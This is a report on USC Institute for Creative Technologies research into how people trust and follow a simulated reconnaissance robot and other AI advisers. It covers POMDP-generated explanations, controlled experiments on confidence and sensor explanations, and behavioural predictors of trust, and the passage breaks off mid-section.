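# Human–AI trust, teaming and explanation research at the USC Institute for Creative Technologies

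## The problem of trust in a robot teammate, and the simulated robot built to study it

The Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT) is an Army-sponsored research centre at the University of Southern California (USC). Since about 2015, a group of its researchers has studied when people follow the advice of a robot or another AI teammate, and how the machine's explanations change what they do. Much of this work uses a simulated robot that scouts buildings for danger.

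ICT began in 1999 with an Army contract to bring computer scientists together with film and game studios, and it is best known for training simulations and virtual humans. Its present five-year contract is worth $181.3 million, or up to $362.6 million with a five-year option (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2024). In October 2026 it was still an Army research centre and belonged to both USC's engineering school and its school of computing and AI, according to *AI Platform Earns VA Approval to Support Veterans* (Bathurst, 2026).

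ICT's partner in the robot studies is the Army Research Laboratory (ARL), the Army's only laboratory for fundamental research, according to the U.S. Army's *New director takes helm at Army Research Laboratory* (2026). ARL paid for the early studies, and Susan Hill, who led its work on human–robot interaction, co-wrote them with Ning Wang and David Pynadath of ICT. ARL also planned to base up to 70 researchers at ICT, all doing unclassified work, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Army's New Campus to House 70 Researchers* (2015). Conant's *Army establishes S&T presence with ARL West* (2016) reported that the branch, ARL West, opened there in April 2016 and focused on how people use information to make decisions.

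### An earlier attempt at explanation

ICT had already built a system that explained the behaviour of simulated soldiers. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) described its use in Full Spectrum Command, a training game in which an Army captain commands about 120 computer-controlled infantrymen. The captain gives orders to platoons, and the software breaks each order into smaller tasks for squads and four-man teams. By the time an order reaches an individual soldier, the captain may no longer recognise it, and may blame the software when the mission fails.

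To address this, the game logged thousands of events per mission. Afterwards, the captain could replay the mission, click on any friendly soldier and pick from a short list of questions: what the platoon's task was, how far along it was, how the platoon was organised, how many soldiers it had and how much ammunition remained. The software answered by filling in a ready-made sentence from the log. Because the list was fixed, it included only questions the software could answer.

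The game's task library specified that a platoon should secure a building's perimeter before assaulting it but did not include a reason for this sequence, so the system could not answer a captain who asked why. The developers also removed the answers about squads and teams, partly because they exposed behaviour that departed from Army doctrine. Nobody had tested whether the explanations helped. The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003, but its results did not cover the explanations.

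The robot work, a decade later, differed in both respects. Its decision model contains goals and probabilities that software can use to produce at least some reasons. The researchers built the simulation to measure how those reasons affect people.

### What counts as trust

People who work with a machine may misuse it, by relying on it when they should not, or disuse it, by failing to rely on it when they should. Parasuraman and Riley introduced this pair of terms in 1997, and ICT's researchers used them to define their problem. The aim is trust calibration, which means matching reliance on a machine to how reliable it is, case by case as well as on average.

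Trust is hard to measure because the word can refer to an opinion or to an action. Wang, Pynadath and Hill measured both in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*. They measured the opinion as self-reported trust, using a questionnaire in which people rated the robot. The questions came from a model of trustworthiness that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995 for people in organisations. The model has three factors: ability (whether the other party is competent), benevolence (whether it gives weight to my interests) and integrity (whether it keeps to principles I accept). They measured the action as compliance, the share of the robot's recommendations that a person follows.

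People cannot exaggerate their compliance on a form, as they can their trust, but compliance doesn't show whether that trust is well calibrated. Suppose a robot assesses eight buildings and wrongly calls one safe. A person who overrides it only on that building has a compliance of seven in eight. So does a person who overrides it only on a building it assessed correctly, and then walks unprotected into the dangerous one. Only the first person is well calibrated. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know whether each decision was correct, which is one reason to run the study in a simulation where the true state of every building is recorded.

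*Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015) reviews earlier research on how people misjudge machines. Freedy and colleagues found that people supervising an unmanned ground vehicle adjusted well when the vehicle was plainly competent or plainly incompetent, but had more trouble when its competence was unclear. Desai and colleagues found that early failures damaged trust more than late ones. Salem and colleagues observed people following instructions from a visibly error-prone robot, at least when little was at stake.

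In a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who were told why an automated aid might err retained more trust in it, even when it was unreliable. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) pointed out this hazard in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*. When an explanation serves as an excuse for errors, it leads to misuse. Whether a rise in trust after an explanation is good therefore depends on how reliable the robot was and whether people's decisions improved.

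### The reconnaissance mission

The team wanted a task with real consequences inside the game, in which the person works beside the robot rather than steering it remotely. *Intelligent Agents for Virtual Simulation of Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2015) lists further requirements, including that each partner has its own work, that the two need to communicate, and that the task contains some source of distrust. The team built two versions of the simulation, a simple one for the web browser and a 3D one.

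In each mission, a person and a robot search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot goes first at each building. It has a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera that can detect gunmen, and a microphone that can pick up conversations in the local language. It then declares the building safe or dangerous, and the person decides whether to put on protective gear before going in.

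Gear takes about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without it is fatal, and the team must then search the whole town again. A person could wear gear everywhere and never be hurt, but time is limited, so people have a reason to consult the robot.

The standard experiments used two versions of the robot. The high-ability robot is always right. The low-ability robot has a faulty camera that sometimes misses gunmen, while its other sensors and its decision-making work normally. Its only mistake is therefore to call a dangerous building safe. This makes the data easy to interpret, because following a wrong recommendation always means walking in unprotected. It also limits what the experiments can show, since people may respond differently to a robot that raises false alarms. The setting is also artificial in that the person learns whether the robot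 was right within moments of entering, and few real users of AI advice get feedback that quickly or clearly.

### How the robot decides

The robot runs on PsychSim, simulation software that Pynadath helped to create. A PsychSim agent weighs the likely benefits and drawbacks of its options, and can also model other agents' goals and beliefs. The reconnaissance robot relies mainly on weighing its options. Its decision model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to choose actions when the state of the world can be inferred only from unreliable observations. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken.

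A POMDP has six parts. Wang and colleagues set them out for the mission as follows.

- The **states**, *S*, are the possible facts of the world: where the robot and the person are, whether a building holds gunmen or chemicals, how healthy the person is, how much time has gone by. Some of these are hidden from the robot.
- The **actions**, *A*, are the robot's options. It can move to a location, and once there it can declare the building safe or dangerous.
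- The **transition probabilities**, *P*, give the chance of each result of an action. If chemicals are present, declaring the building safe has a high chance of harming the person and declaring it dangerous a low one. Neither chance is 0 or 100%, because the person may ignore the advice.
- The **observations**, *Ω*, are the readings that the sensors can return.
- The **observation function**, *O*, gives the chance of each reading in each state. It is where the model stores a sensor's rate of misses and false alarms.
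- The **rewards**, *R*, put a number on each state. Searching every building earns the most, the person's health adds to the total, and elapsed time subtracts from it.

Since the robot cannot see the true state, it works from a belief, written *b*, which here means nothing more than a probability for each possible state. Each new reading changes the belief by Bayes' rule. Provided the danger itself does not change during the scan, the update is

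new *b*(*s*) = *O*(*s*, *a*, *ω*) × *b*(*s*) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all states),

where *s* is a state, *a* the robot's action and *ω* the reading. In words: multiply the old probability of each state by the chance of getting this reading in that state, then rescale so that the results add up to 100%.

PsychSim simulates what would follow from each declaration, given its current belief, and picks the one with the highest expected reward (the reward of each outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up). It looks only a limited number of steps ahead. It also solves the problem only for its current belief, which takes far less computation than working out the best action for every possible belief in advance.

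The experimenters use two of the six parts to vary the robot's ability and benevolence, but they have no similar way to vary its integrity. They lower its ability by making the sensor readings worse or by letting the robot overestimate how accurate its sensors are. They alter its benevolence by changing the weights in the reward. A robot that puts little weight on the person's health will send people into risky buildings to finish sooner.

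### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the experiments. The example assumes that 30% of buildings are dangerous, and that the camera misses 30% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe buildings. Wearing gear adds 40 seconds, and an injury loses the team the equivalent of 180 seconds. (In the actual mission, a death sets the team back more the later it happens, because the team loses more finished work.) The example also assumes that gear protects completely and that the person follows the robot's recommendation.

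Gear is worth wearing when the chance of danger is above about 22% (40 ÷ 180), because the expected loss without it then exceeds 40 seconds.

The camera detects no danger, which happens with 30% of dangerous buildings and 95% of safe ones. The chance of danger before this reading was 30%, which gives 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 for danger and 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 for safety. Dividing 0.09 by the sum of the two, 0.755, puts the chance of danger at about 12%, so the robot declares the building safe.

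Then the microphone picks up a suspicious conversation, which has an 80% chance of occurring in a dangerous building and a 10% chance in a safe one. The products become 0.09 × 0.80 = 0.072 for danger and 0.665 × 0.10 = 0.0665 for safety, so the chance of danger rises to about 52% and the recommendation reverses.

| Evidence so far | Chance of danger | Expected loss without gear | Loss with gear | Recommendation |
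|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 54 seconds | 40 seconds | Dangerous |
| Clear camera reading | 12% | 21 seconds | 40 seconds | Safe |
| Clear camera reading and suspicious conversation | 52% | 94 seconds | 40 seconds | Dangerous |

The recommendation depends on the rewards as much as on the evidence. A less benevolent robot that treated an injury as a loss of only 60 seconds would not recommend gear unless the chance of danger exceeded 67%. Given the same readings, it would call the last building safe.

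It also depends on the observation function. If the camera breaks and reports "clear" everywhere, its readings carry no information, so the real chance of danger stays at 30% and the person should wear gear. But if the robot still uses the camera's old miss rate, it will reason correctly from a wrong figure, calculate a 12% chance of danger, and declare the building safe.

### From the model to sentences

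To explain the robot's decisions, the team wrote sentence templates for each part of the model, and the software fills them in from the robot's current calculations. The examples in the table come from Wang and colleagues, with the injury sentence shortened.

| Part of the model | Example | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, *A* | "I think the doctor's office is safe." | The verdict | The evidence, and how close the decision was |
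| States, *S* | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." | How probable it is that the verdict is right | Which sensor the figure rests on, and what a mistake would cost |
| Transition probabilities, *P* | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured" (without gear) | What the risk means for the person | The sensor readings and the time cost |
| Observations, *Ω* | "My sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." | What a sensor picked up in this building | How reliable the sensor is, and how the robot combined its readings |
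| Observation function, *O* | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." | A sensor's general weakness | Whether it failed this time |
| Rewards, *R* | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." | Which goals count in the decision | How heavily each goal counts |

Some templates need only a lookup, and others a small calculation. For the injury sentence, the software multiplies the robot's probability for each possible state by the chance of injury there without protection, then adds up the results. For the sentence about image processing, it adds up the probabilities of every reading other than "gunmen" in states where gunmen are present, then divides by the total for all readings in those states. The reward sentences are cruder because they depend only on whether the expected rewards for the person's safety and for time, computed separately, are positive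 or negative, so a narrow trade-off and an overwhelming one can produce the same wording.

Wang and colleagues chose to use percentages, drawing on research into how people understand risk. That research included a study of medical trade-off decisions in which participants performed better with "67%" than with "2 out of 3", although they said they preferred words to numbers.

Wang and colleagues presented the method as suitable for any POMDP. This is true of the calculations, but somebody has to write new phrases for every action, observation and goal in each new setting.

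Most of the experiments compared two kinds of message. Both gave the machine's recommendation, but a confidence explanation added the machine's probability that the recommendation was right, while an observation explanation added what each sensor had detected. In the worked example, the confidence explanation for the last building would read "dangerous, 52% confident". Gear is worth wearing whenever the probability of danger is above 22%, but many people would take 52% for a coin toss and leave the gear off. The figure would be correct but would mislead anyone who forgot to weigh the consequences of each choice.

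The robot's stated confidence can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that probability and confidence are different concepts and that they used one to approximate the other. More seriously, the figure comes from the robot's own model, so the robot with the broken camera would announce 88% confidence that the building was safe when the true figure was 70%. The designers counted on disagreement between sensors to warn the person. If the camera misses a gunman but another sensor picks up something suspicious, the robot's confidence in its mistaken "safe" finding drops.

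Observation explanations make that disagreement visible, provided they include the right sensors. The first version reported only the chemical sensor and the camera. A person could work out from it that the camera was unreliable but still not know what to do when the camera reported no gunmen, because the message contained no other evidence about gunmen. This version did not improve people's results, and the team added the microphone. If the microphone picks up a suspicious conversation in a building where the camera detects nobody, the person has a reason to put the gear on.

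With the microphone included, observation explanations did about as well as confidence explanations in helping people who worked with the low-ability robot. But after reading the sensor reports for several buildings, a person can also work out that the camera needs repair, which isn't possible from percentages that show only that the robot is sometimes unsure.

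## Controlled experiments on what the machine tells its teammate

### Sensor reports and percentages from a faulty robot

ICT first compared these explanations in a two-round online experiment with American participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person played three missions with one version of the robot, which was either always right or had the faulty camera. In the first round, the robot gave its recommendation alone or with two sensor readings. The second round added the confidence explanation and the three-sensor version, which included the microphone. Wang and colleagues reported the following averages for people who worked with the faulty robot.

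| Message | Missions completed | Correct decisions | Compliance | Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | Felt understanding (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 52.2% | 71.9% | 74.2% | 4.31 | 3.66 |
| With two sensor readings | 43.0% | 74.0% | 77.0% | 4.28 | 4.46 |
| With three sensor readings | 93.7% | 87.0% | 81.5% | 6.07 | 5.71 |
| With confidence | 97.0% | 91.9% | 84.6% | 6.15 | 5.51 |

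Both second-round messages worked far better than two readings or none. The apparent harm from two readings (43% against 52%) was not statistically significant.

Compliance is a poor indicator of these results. It rose by at most about ten points, and the increase was not significant. Wang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between compliance and mission success (r = .049, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

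Explanations greatly changed people's opinions of the robot. Those who got a useful explanation rated the faulty robot's ability at just over 6 out of 7, close to the 6.2 to 6.6 that other participants gave the robot that never erred. Their decisions also improved, which distinguishes this result from the excuse effect in Dzindolet and colleagues' study. Wang and colleagues suggested that participants trusted the robot more because its explanations made it more useful. They were more concerned that the confidence figure raised people's sense of understanding, since a percentage doesn't show how the robot reached its verdict.

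With the robot that was always right, explanations made no significant difference to anything the team measured, but with only 21 to 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Participants completed 77% of missions without an explanation, 92% with three sensor readings and 95% with a confidence figure. They did not always follow the robot's advice, accepting 93.4% of recommendations without an explanation and 87.8% of those with a confidence figure, a difference that may be due to chance.

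Two 2016 papers report results from this same experiment, so they are not independent replications. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* covers 140 people, and *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations* covers 202 because it adds the groups that saw two sensor readings. The averages are the same for the conditions they share.

Incomplete responses occurred only where the robot gave explanations. With the faulty robot, the team assigned 25 people to each of the two successful explanations, but analysed only 19 for the confidence explanation and 18 for the three-sensor explanation. If the missing people gave up because they were struggling, the results overstate how much the explanations helped. But even if every missing person had failed every mission, the completion rates would have been about 74% and 67%, against 52% without an explanation. The "recommendation only" group also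 belonged to the first round and the successful explanations to the second. Because people were randomly assigned only within a round, the most important comparison was not randomised.

### The same percentages at a military college

*Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018) reports the next experiment, which used 61 students at a US military college instead of online workers. Each student played eight missions of 15 buildings, with a new robot each time. Every robot was wrong about three buildings per mission, an accuracy of 80%. Half of the robots attached a confidence figure to their recommendations.

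The penalties had changed too. An injury now took three minutes off the team's ten-minute clock instead of sending the team back to the start. Gear took 20 seconds to put on and 20 to take off, so wearing it in all 15 buildings would use the full ten minutes, while three injuries would use nine.

| Measure | Recommendation only | With confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
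| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score on identifying the faulty part (0–1) | .414 | .275 |
| Right recommendations followed (estimate) | about 86% | about 90% |
| Wrong recommendations followed (estimate) | nearly all | about 35% |

All five measured differences were statistically significant. Students who saw no confidence figures scored 69%, below the 80% they would have scored by always obeying the robot.

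The last two rows are not in the paper, but its averages imply them. Let *r* be the share of right recommendations that students followed and *w* the share of wrong ones. Assume that a correct decision means wearing gear exactly when there is danger. Following right advice is then always correct, and following wrong advice never is:

compliance = 0.8*r* + 0.2*w*

correct decisions = 0.8*r* + 0.2(1 − *w*)

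Adding the two equations gives *r*, and subtracting them gives *w*. Without confidence figures, *w* comes out at 101%, which is within rounding error of 100%. So students in that condition followed practically all of the robot's wrong recommendations, and also overrode about one in seven of its correct ones. With the figures, they followed about one in three of the wrong recommendations.

The assumption matters because Wang and colleagues described a correct decision only as, for example, one "ending in safety", which might include wearing gear needlessly in a safe building. The team seems to have scored decisions more strictly than that, judging by its 2016 data. It used the same phrase then, but with the perfect robot, compliance and correct decisions were identical in every condition, as they would be if needless gear counted as a mistake. If the 2018 scoring did credit needless gear,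 the estimate for bare recommendations hardly changes, but students given confidence figures could have followed up to about 75% of the wrong recommendations, assuming that all the robot's errors were missed dangers.

Correct decisions rose while compliance fell, which can happen only if students became more selective about the advice they rejected. This is better evidence of improved calibration than the one Wang and colleagues cited, that compliance fell to 78.9%, close to the robot's accuracy of 80%. That match proves little by itself, because average compliance does not show which recommendations the students rejected.

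The direction of the change in compliance doesn't show whether decisions improved either. In the 2016 experiment, compliance rose from 74% to 85% when the faulty robot gave a confidence figure, and decisions still improved. That robot was wrong about one time in six, so the same equations suggest that people went from following 78% of right recommendations to 96%, and from 57% of wrong ones to 28%. These figures are rougher, because a death made people search the town again and so changed the mix of buildings they faced. But they suggest that the confidence figure helped with two different problems, since the online participants had been rejecting a lot of good advice and the students had mainly been accepting bad advice.

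After each mission, students were worse at naming the components that needed repair when the robot had given percentages, even though they felt they understood it better. Wang and colleagues guessed that students with percentages relied on the numbers, while those without had to work out for themselves what was wrong. This is the clearest case in the series of people's ratings and test results moving in opposite directions, and it casts doubt on the 2016 ratings of understanding, which nobody had checked with a test. The 2018 robots never reported their sensor readings, so the experiment does not show whether observation explanations would have raised the score.

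### A dog's face and a promise to improve

The eight robots also differed in appearance and in how they handled mistakes. Half looked like dogs, with ears, a nose and highlighted eyes, and half were ordinary machines on wheels. After the first mission, the students rated their trust in the wheeled machine at 4.39 and in the dog at 3.58, although the researchers had expected people to extend some of their trust in real dogs to the robot one. From the second mission on, there was no significant difference in trust, and appearance never affected compliance or correct decisions. Wang and colleagues suggested that a machine-like robot may seem better equipped for a job that depends on sensors.

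The explanations affected trust from the first mission onward. After that mission, trust was 2.91 without confidence figures and 5.00 with them. Each student had worked with only one robot by then, so the gap cannot come from comparing one robot's explanations with another's.

Half the robots also admitted each error and promised to update their algorithms back at base. These messages had no significant effect on any measure. They may have raised trust slightly when the robot gave no explanations, from 2.86 to 3.13, but that difference fell just short of significance. The promise had little chance to work, since the robot behaved the same way for the rest of the mission and the student never saw it again.

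### A robot that did learn

ICT then built a robot that changed its behaviour during the mission. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams* (Pynadath, Gurney and Wang, 2022) replaced the POMDP with model-free reinforcement learning. The robot learns by trying recommendations and gradually favouring those that worked for a given set of sensor readings, because it has no table of sensor error rates to reason from.

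This makes the robot harder to explain, because it has no explicit probabilities to put into a sentence, and the same sensor readings may lead to different advice later. The team had the software express the robot's current policy as a decision tree, a series of questions about the readings that ends in a recommendation. The path through the tree gave the reason for the recommendation. When the robot updated its policy, the software compared the new tree with the old one to identify what the robot had learned.

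In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), participants searched 45 locations with one of three robots. The first robot gave only its recommendation. The second also gave the reading behind it, such as traces of dangerous chemicals. The third gave both and, after seeing the outcome, reported what it had learned. In one example, it said that it had been wrong about the Unemployment Office and had updated its model, but would still give the same recommendation if it got the same readings again.

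People who heard about both the decision and the learning followed more of the robot's advice than either of the other groups. They also made more correct decisions, so they were not simply more obedient. The extra compliance seemed to come from advice *not* to wear gear, which is riskier to follow.

This result and the failed promise of 2018 don't settle whether an admission of error works if the robot really does learn, because the two experiments differ in too many ways. The 2022 message was also much more informative. A person who knows that the robot will repeat its advice for the same readings can plan to override it, whereas a promise to improve after the mission doesn't help at the next building.

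### An AI trained on its own mistakes

A confidence figure comes from the same model that makes the mistakes. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tried to address this with a separate model that predicts when the main one will fail. They also replaced the battlefield scenario with a task in which 272 online participants saw a person's age, education, job and similar details from US census data, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year.

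The AI helper was a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, and it was right about 80% of new cases. The researchers then trained another decision tree on the same people to predict whether the forest had judged each person correctly. This "flaw tree" was correct 66% of the time on data where guessing would score 50%. One probable reason for the modest result is that it learned from the forest's errors on the forest's own training cases, where the forest made only half as many errors as on new ones.

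The flaw tree could in principle give reasons by showing which features tend to go with errors. The researchers worried that this would overwhelm people, so they showed participants only the AI's accuracy for similar individuals beside its overall accuracy of 80%, and the experiment compared these two kinds of percentage.

Each participant worked under one of five conditions and made 40 paid judgements after ten practice ones. People with no AI got 78.0% right. Those who saw only the AI's prediction got 79.0%, and those who were also told that it was 80% accurate got 79.6%. Neither score was significantly better than working alone. People who saw a confidence figure for each case got 82.5%, and those who saw the self-assessment got 81.5%. Both groups did significantly better than the unaided group, by one or two judgements in 40, and slightly better than the AI, which got 32 of the 40 right.

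The more interesting results come from the eight cases the AI got wrong. The researchers chose these so that the percentage was suitably low in four and misleadingly high in the other four. The table converts their results into odds of following the AI, relative to people who saw only its prediction. A figure of 2 means the odds doubled.

| Added information | AI right | AI wrong, low percentage | AI wrong, high percentage |
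|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 1.3 | 1.4 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Confidence | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Self-assessment | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Both kinds of percentage helped when they were informative and did harm when they were not. Over all eight wrong predictions, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and neither group that saw a percentage followed significantly less bad advice than people who saw the prediction alone. Behzad and colleagues concluded that the self-assessment calibrated trust slightly better than plain confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant. The design made a difference unlikely, because the researchers had picked cases in which both percentages fell on the same side of 80%.

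ICT's executive director, Randall Hill (2025), gave a more favorable account in *How ICT Trains AI to Understand Humans (and vice versa)*. He described "humble" agents that disclose their limitations, and reported that in trials with 272 participants, people who worked with them calibrated their trust more effectively and made better decisions. Only about a fifth of the participants worked with the self-assessing AI. They did make better decisions than people with no AI, but an ordinary confidence score helped at least as much. Hill does not mention that people were also more likely to follow the self-assessing AI when it was wrong and overconfident.

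Unlike the robot experiments, this one found no significant differences in what people thought of the AI. Participants who saw the self-assessment did not even rate the AI as more aware of its own limitations.

### When the confidence is wrong

In the robot studies, disagreement between the sensors tended to lower the robot's confidence when it was making a mistake, but real systems may lack this advantage. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a 2026 study by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues at the University of Milano-Bicocca, shows what happens when confidence doesn't track accuracy. In the study, 184 people were given 20 hard logic puzzles. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw a scripted AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right half the time, compared with 26% for people in a pilot.

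The AI's confidence label was well calibrated in eight puzzles, meaning high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and the reverse in seven. Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels were well calibrated and by 2 points, a gain indistinguishable from zero, when they were not. With badly calibrated labels, people who had been right were more likely to switch to a wrong answer given with high confidence, and people who had been wrong usually rejected a right answer given with low confidence.

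The puzzles came in a fixed order and different puzzles carried different labels, so some of the gap may reflect the puzzles' difficulty. But the pattern agrees with Behzad and colleagues' four overconfident errors. People largely accept a confidence statement as given and have little means of telling when it is wrong. Their usefulness ratings would not have alerted a designer to the problem. On a four-point scale, Fregosi and colleagues found that advice with well-calibrated labels averaged 2.21 and advice with badly calibrated labels 2.09, whereas advice labelled high confidence averaged 2.48 and advice labelled low confidence 1.87.

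A general warning about AI error doesn't require a reliable figure for every case. In three experiments with a medical setting, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that such a warning made people less likely to adopt the AI's biases (*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*). Behzad and colleagues' participants who learned that the AI was 80% accurate could infer that it would be wrong one time in five, yet they became more willing to follow it, with no significant gain in accuracy. The figure may have seemed more like a recommendation than a warning to people who were getting 78% on their own.

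## What users' recorded choices and questionnaires reveal

Each robot in ICT's experiments explained itself the same way to everyone, but people differed in how well they could use the explanation. In the four missions where the robots gave military-college students confidence figures, 11 students made no mistakes, while 14 made mistakes in every mission. A robot that could tell these two groups apart might give the second group a different explanation.

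To do so, it has to estimate a person's trust during the task, because trust changes as the robot gets things right and wrong. The students' survey had 43 questions, which would be impractical for a robot to ask a teammate before and after every building, as Pynadath, Wang and colleagues pointed out in *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams* (2018). But the robot can record whether the person follows its advice.

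ICT's researchers studied what those records reveal by going back to three earlier experiments. The table gives the number of people in each analysis.

| Original experiment | Signs of trust (2017) | Sequences of choices (2018) | Questionnaire and first choice (2023) | Ratings of the robot (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, three missions of 8 buildings | 105 | – | 198 | 199 |
| Military college, eight missions of 15 buildings | – | up to 72 | 49 | – |
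| Online, one mission of 45 buildings | – | – | 148 | 159 |

Reanalysis of this kind can show which behaviours and opinions go together, but not whether one causes the other, because the experimenters assigned people to robots and explanations, not to levels of trust. Two analyses that agree may also be drawing on the same people. All three experiments used the same task, with a robot that was right at least 80% of the time, so following its advice was usually the correct choice.

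### Four possible signs of trust

*The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2017) tested four behaviours that a robot might use to estimate trust. The data came from the 105 online participants who had worked with the faulty robot and rated its ability after each mission.

The first behaviour was whether people followed the robot's first recommendation in a new mission, a choice they made straight after rating the robot at the end of the previous one. Those who followed the recommendation had rated the robot significantly higher than those who did not. This confirms that the ratings have some connection with behaviour, but only for choices made just after a survey.

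The second was whether people followed a wrong recommendation from the robot and the correct one after it. Those who ignored the wrong recommendation and followed the correct one reported the most trust. The other three combinations, including following both and ignoring both, did not differ significantly from one another. People can therefore ignore bad advice and still trust the robot highly. A robot can use this sign only after detecting its error, so the sign is less useful for robots that rarely make errors.

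The last two were the share of recommendations people followed and the share of their decisions that were correct. The table shows how strongly each correlated with trust in the robot's ability.

| Behaviour | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | −.01 | .24 | .28 |
| Correct decisions | .26 | .35 | .54 |

Correct decisions were the better indicator of trust in every mission. Wang and colleagues concluded that trust may depend more on understanding when the robot is right than on believing that it is right.

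A simpler explanation for at least part of this result is that the correlations pool people who received four different kinds of message. The original experiment had already found that people given a useful explanation made better decisions and rated the robot much higher. Pooling the groups would therefore produce a correlation even if trust and correct decisions were unrelated within each group. Since the robot already has data on which explanation it is giving, the person's record of correct decisions may add less information than it appears to from these figures.

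### Matching people who chose alike

Pynadath and colleagues tried to predict individual survey answers from the military-college data. Every student visited the same buildings in the same order and received the same verdicts, so each mission can be treated as a sequence of 15 choices to follow or ignore. They measured how alike two students were by counting the buildings where their choices differed, then used the most similar students' answers to predict a new student's.

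In the second mission, five other students had made the choices most similar to one student's. Three of the five had answered 6 out of 7 when asked whether the robot was capable of performing its tasks. This gave a 60% predicted chance that the student would also answer 6, which the student did. Only 23% of all students gave that answer.

For this question, the matches gave a better forecast than the whole group did for 84% of students. For "I understand how the robot makes its decisions", the share was 68%, and only 52% when the researchers used just the more common sequences. These figures show how many forecasts improved, but not by how much. They suggest that people's choices are a better guide to what they think of the robot's competence than to whether they feel they understand it, though the latter is the information a robot would most need before changing its explanation.

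The same data show that compliance can mean little. Four patterns were especially common in the second mission, in which the robot made three errors.

| Pattern | Students | Compliance | Wrong recommendations followed | Right recommendations ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the robot | 11 | 100% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| Makes every decision correctly | 8 | 80% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| Follows only when confidence is about 90% or more | 6 | 73% | 0 of 3 | 1 of 12 |
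| Never wears gear | 5 | 93% | 3 of 3 | 1 of 12 |

The students who never wore gear behaved as if the robot were not there. Their choices still matched its advice 93% of the time, because it called 14 of the 15 buildings safe. Pynadath and colleagues attributed the behavior of the three students who never wore gear in any mission to motivation rather than trust. They thought these students minded the boredom of waiting for the gear more than the game's penalty for an injury.

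The table also helps to explain why confidence figures worked so well at the college. In this mission, the robot's confidence was 63% for each of its errors and at least 86% for each correct verdict, so a student who ignored every recommendation below 80% would have made no mistakes. Students completed more than 100 perfect missions with confidence figures and none without them. Those who set their cut-off too high needed only to learn a lower one, which an adaptive robot could help them do.

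Some students seemed to need a particular type of robot to make correct decisions. Six made correct decisions in both missions with a machine-like robot that gave confidence figures, but not with the dog-like one, and one student did the reverse. Pynadath and colleagues suggested that a robot could try to detect such preferences. But each student had only two missions with each type, and groups this small could easily arise by chance.

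### Predicting the next choice

Matching whole sequences works only if earlier people faced the same buildings in the same order. A Markov model avoids this limitation by keeping an estimate of the person's current state and updating it after each event. Pynadath, Wang and Kamireddy introduced one for predicting trust behaviour in 2019. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) describes it as a way for a robot to revise its estimate of a person's trust as they work together. Such models typically start from something like a questionnaire score, and the robot doesn't need to ask again after that.

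A common way to infer trust from people's choices is a hidden Markov model, in which trust is a state that nobody can observe directly. Suppose, for illustration, that people with high trust follow 90% of recommendations, people with low trust follow 50%, and the robot initially gives each state a probability of 50%. If the person then ignores a recommendation, the probability of high trust falls, by Bayes' rule, to 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 17%.

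The model then allows trust to change. If the recommendation was right, perhaps 20% of people with low trust move to high trust, and 5% of those with high trust move to low trust. That raises the probability of high trust to about 33%, and the model predicts a 63% chance that the person will follow the next recommendation.

In *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, another group, Li et al., fitted a hidden Markov model to data from experiments with human participants. It predicted when people would rely on an AI more accurately than the alternatives they tested. This supports the general approach, but a model can predict reliance well even if its hidden state isn't trust. For example, a reluctance to wear gear would also make a person's choices consistent over time.

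### A questionnaire against a single choice

A robot that knew how trusting people were before a mission could adapt to them from the start. Researchers often try to measure this with the Disposition to Trust Inventory, a set of 12 statements such as "most people are honest in their dealings with others". Participants in all three ICT experiments completed it beforehand. Gurney and colleagues compared it with a much simpler predictor, whether the person followed the robot's first recommendation. The U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for part of the work.

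For each experiment, the researchers predicted later compliance from the experimental conditions alone, such as the type of explanation. They then added the questionnaire score or the first choice and tested whether the prediction improved. The table gives changes in compliance in percentage points. "Variation explained" is the share of person-to-person differences in compliance that a prediction accounts for.

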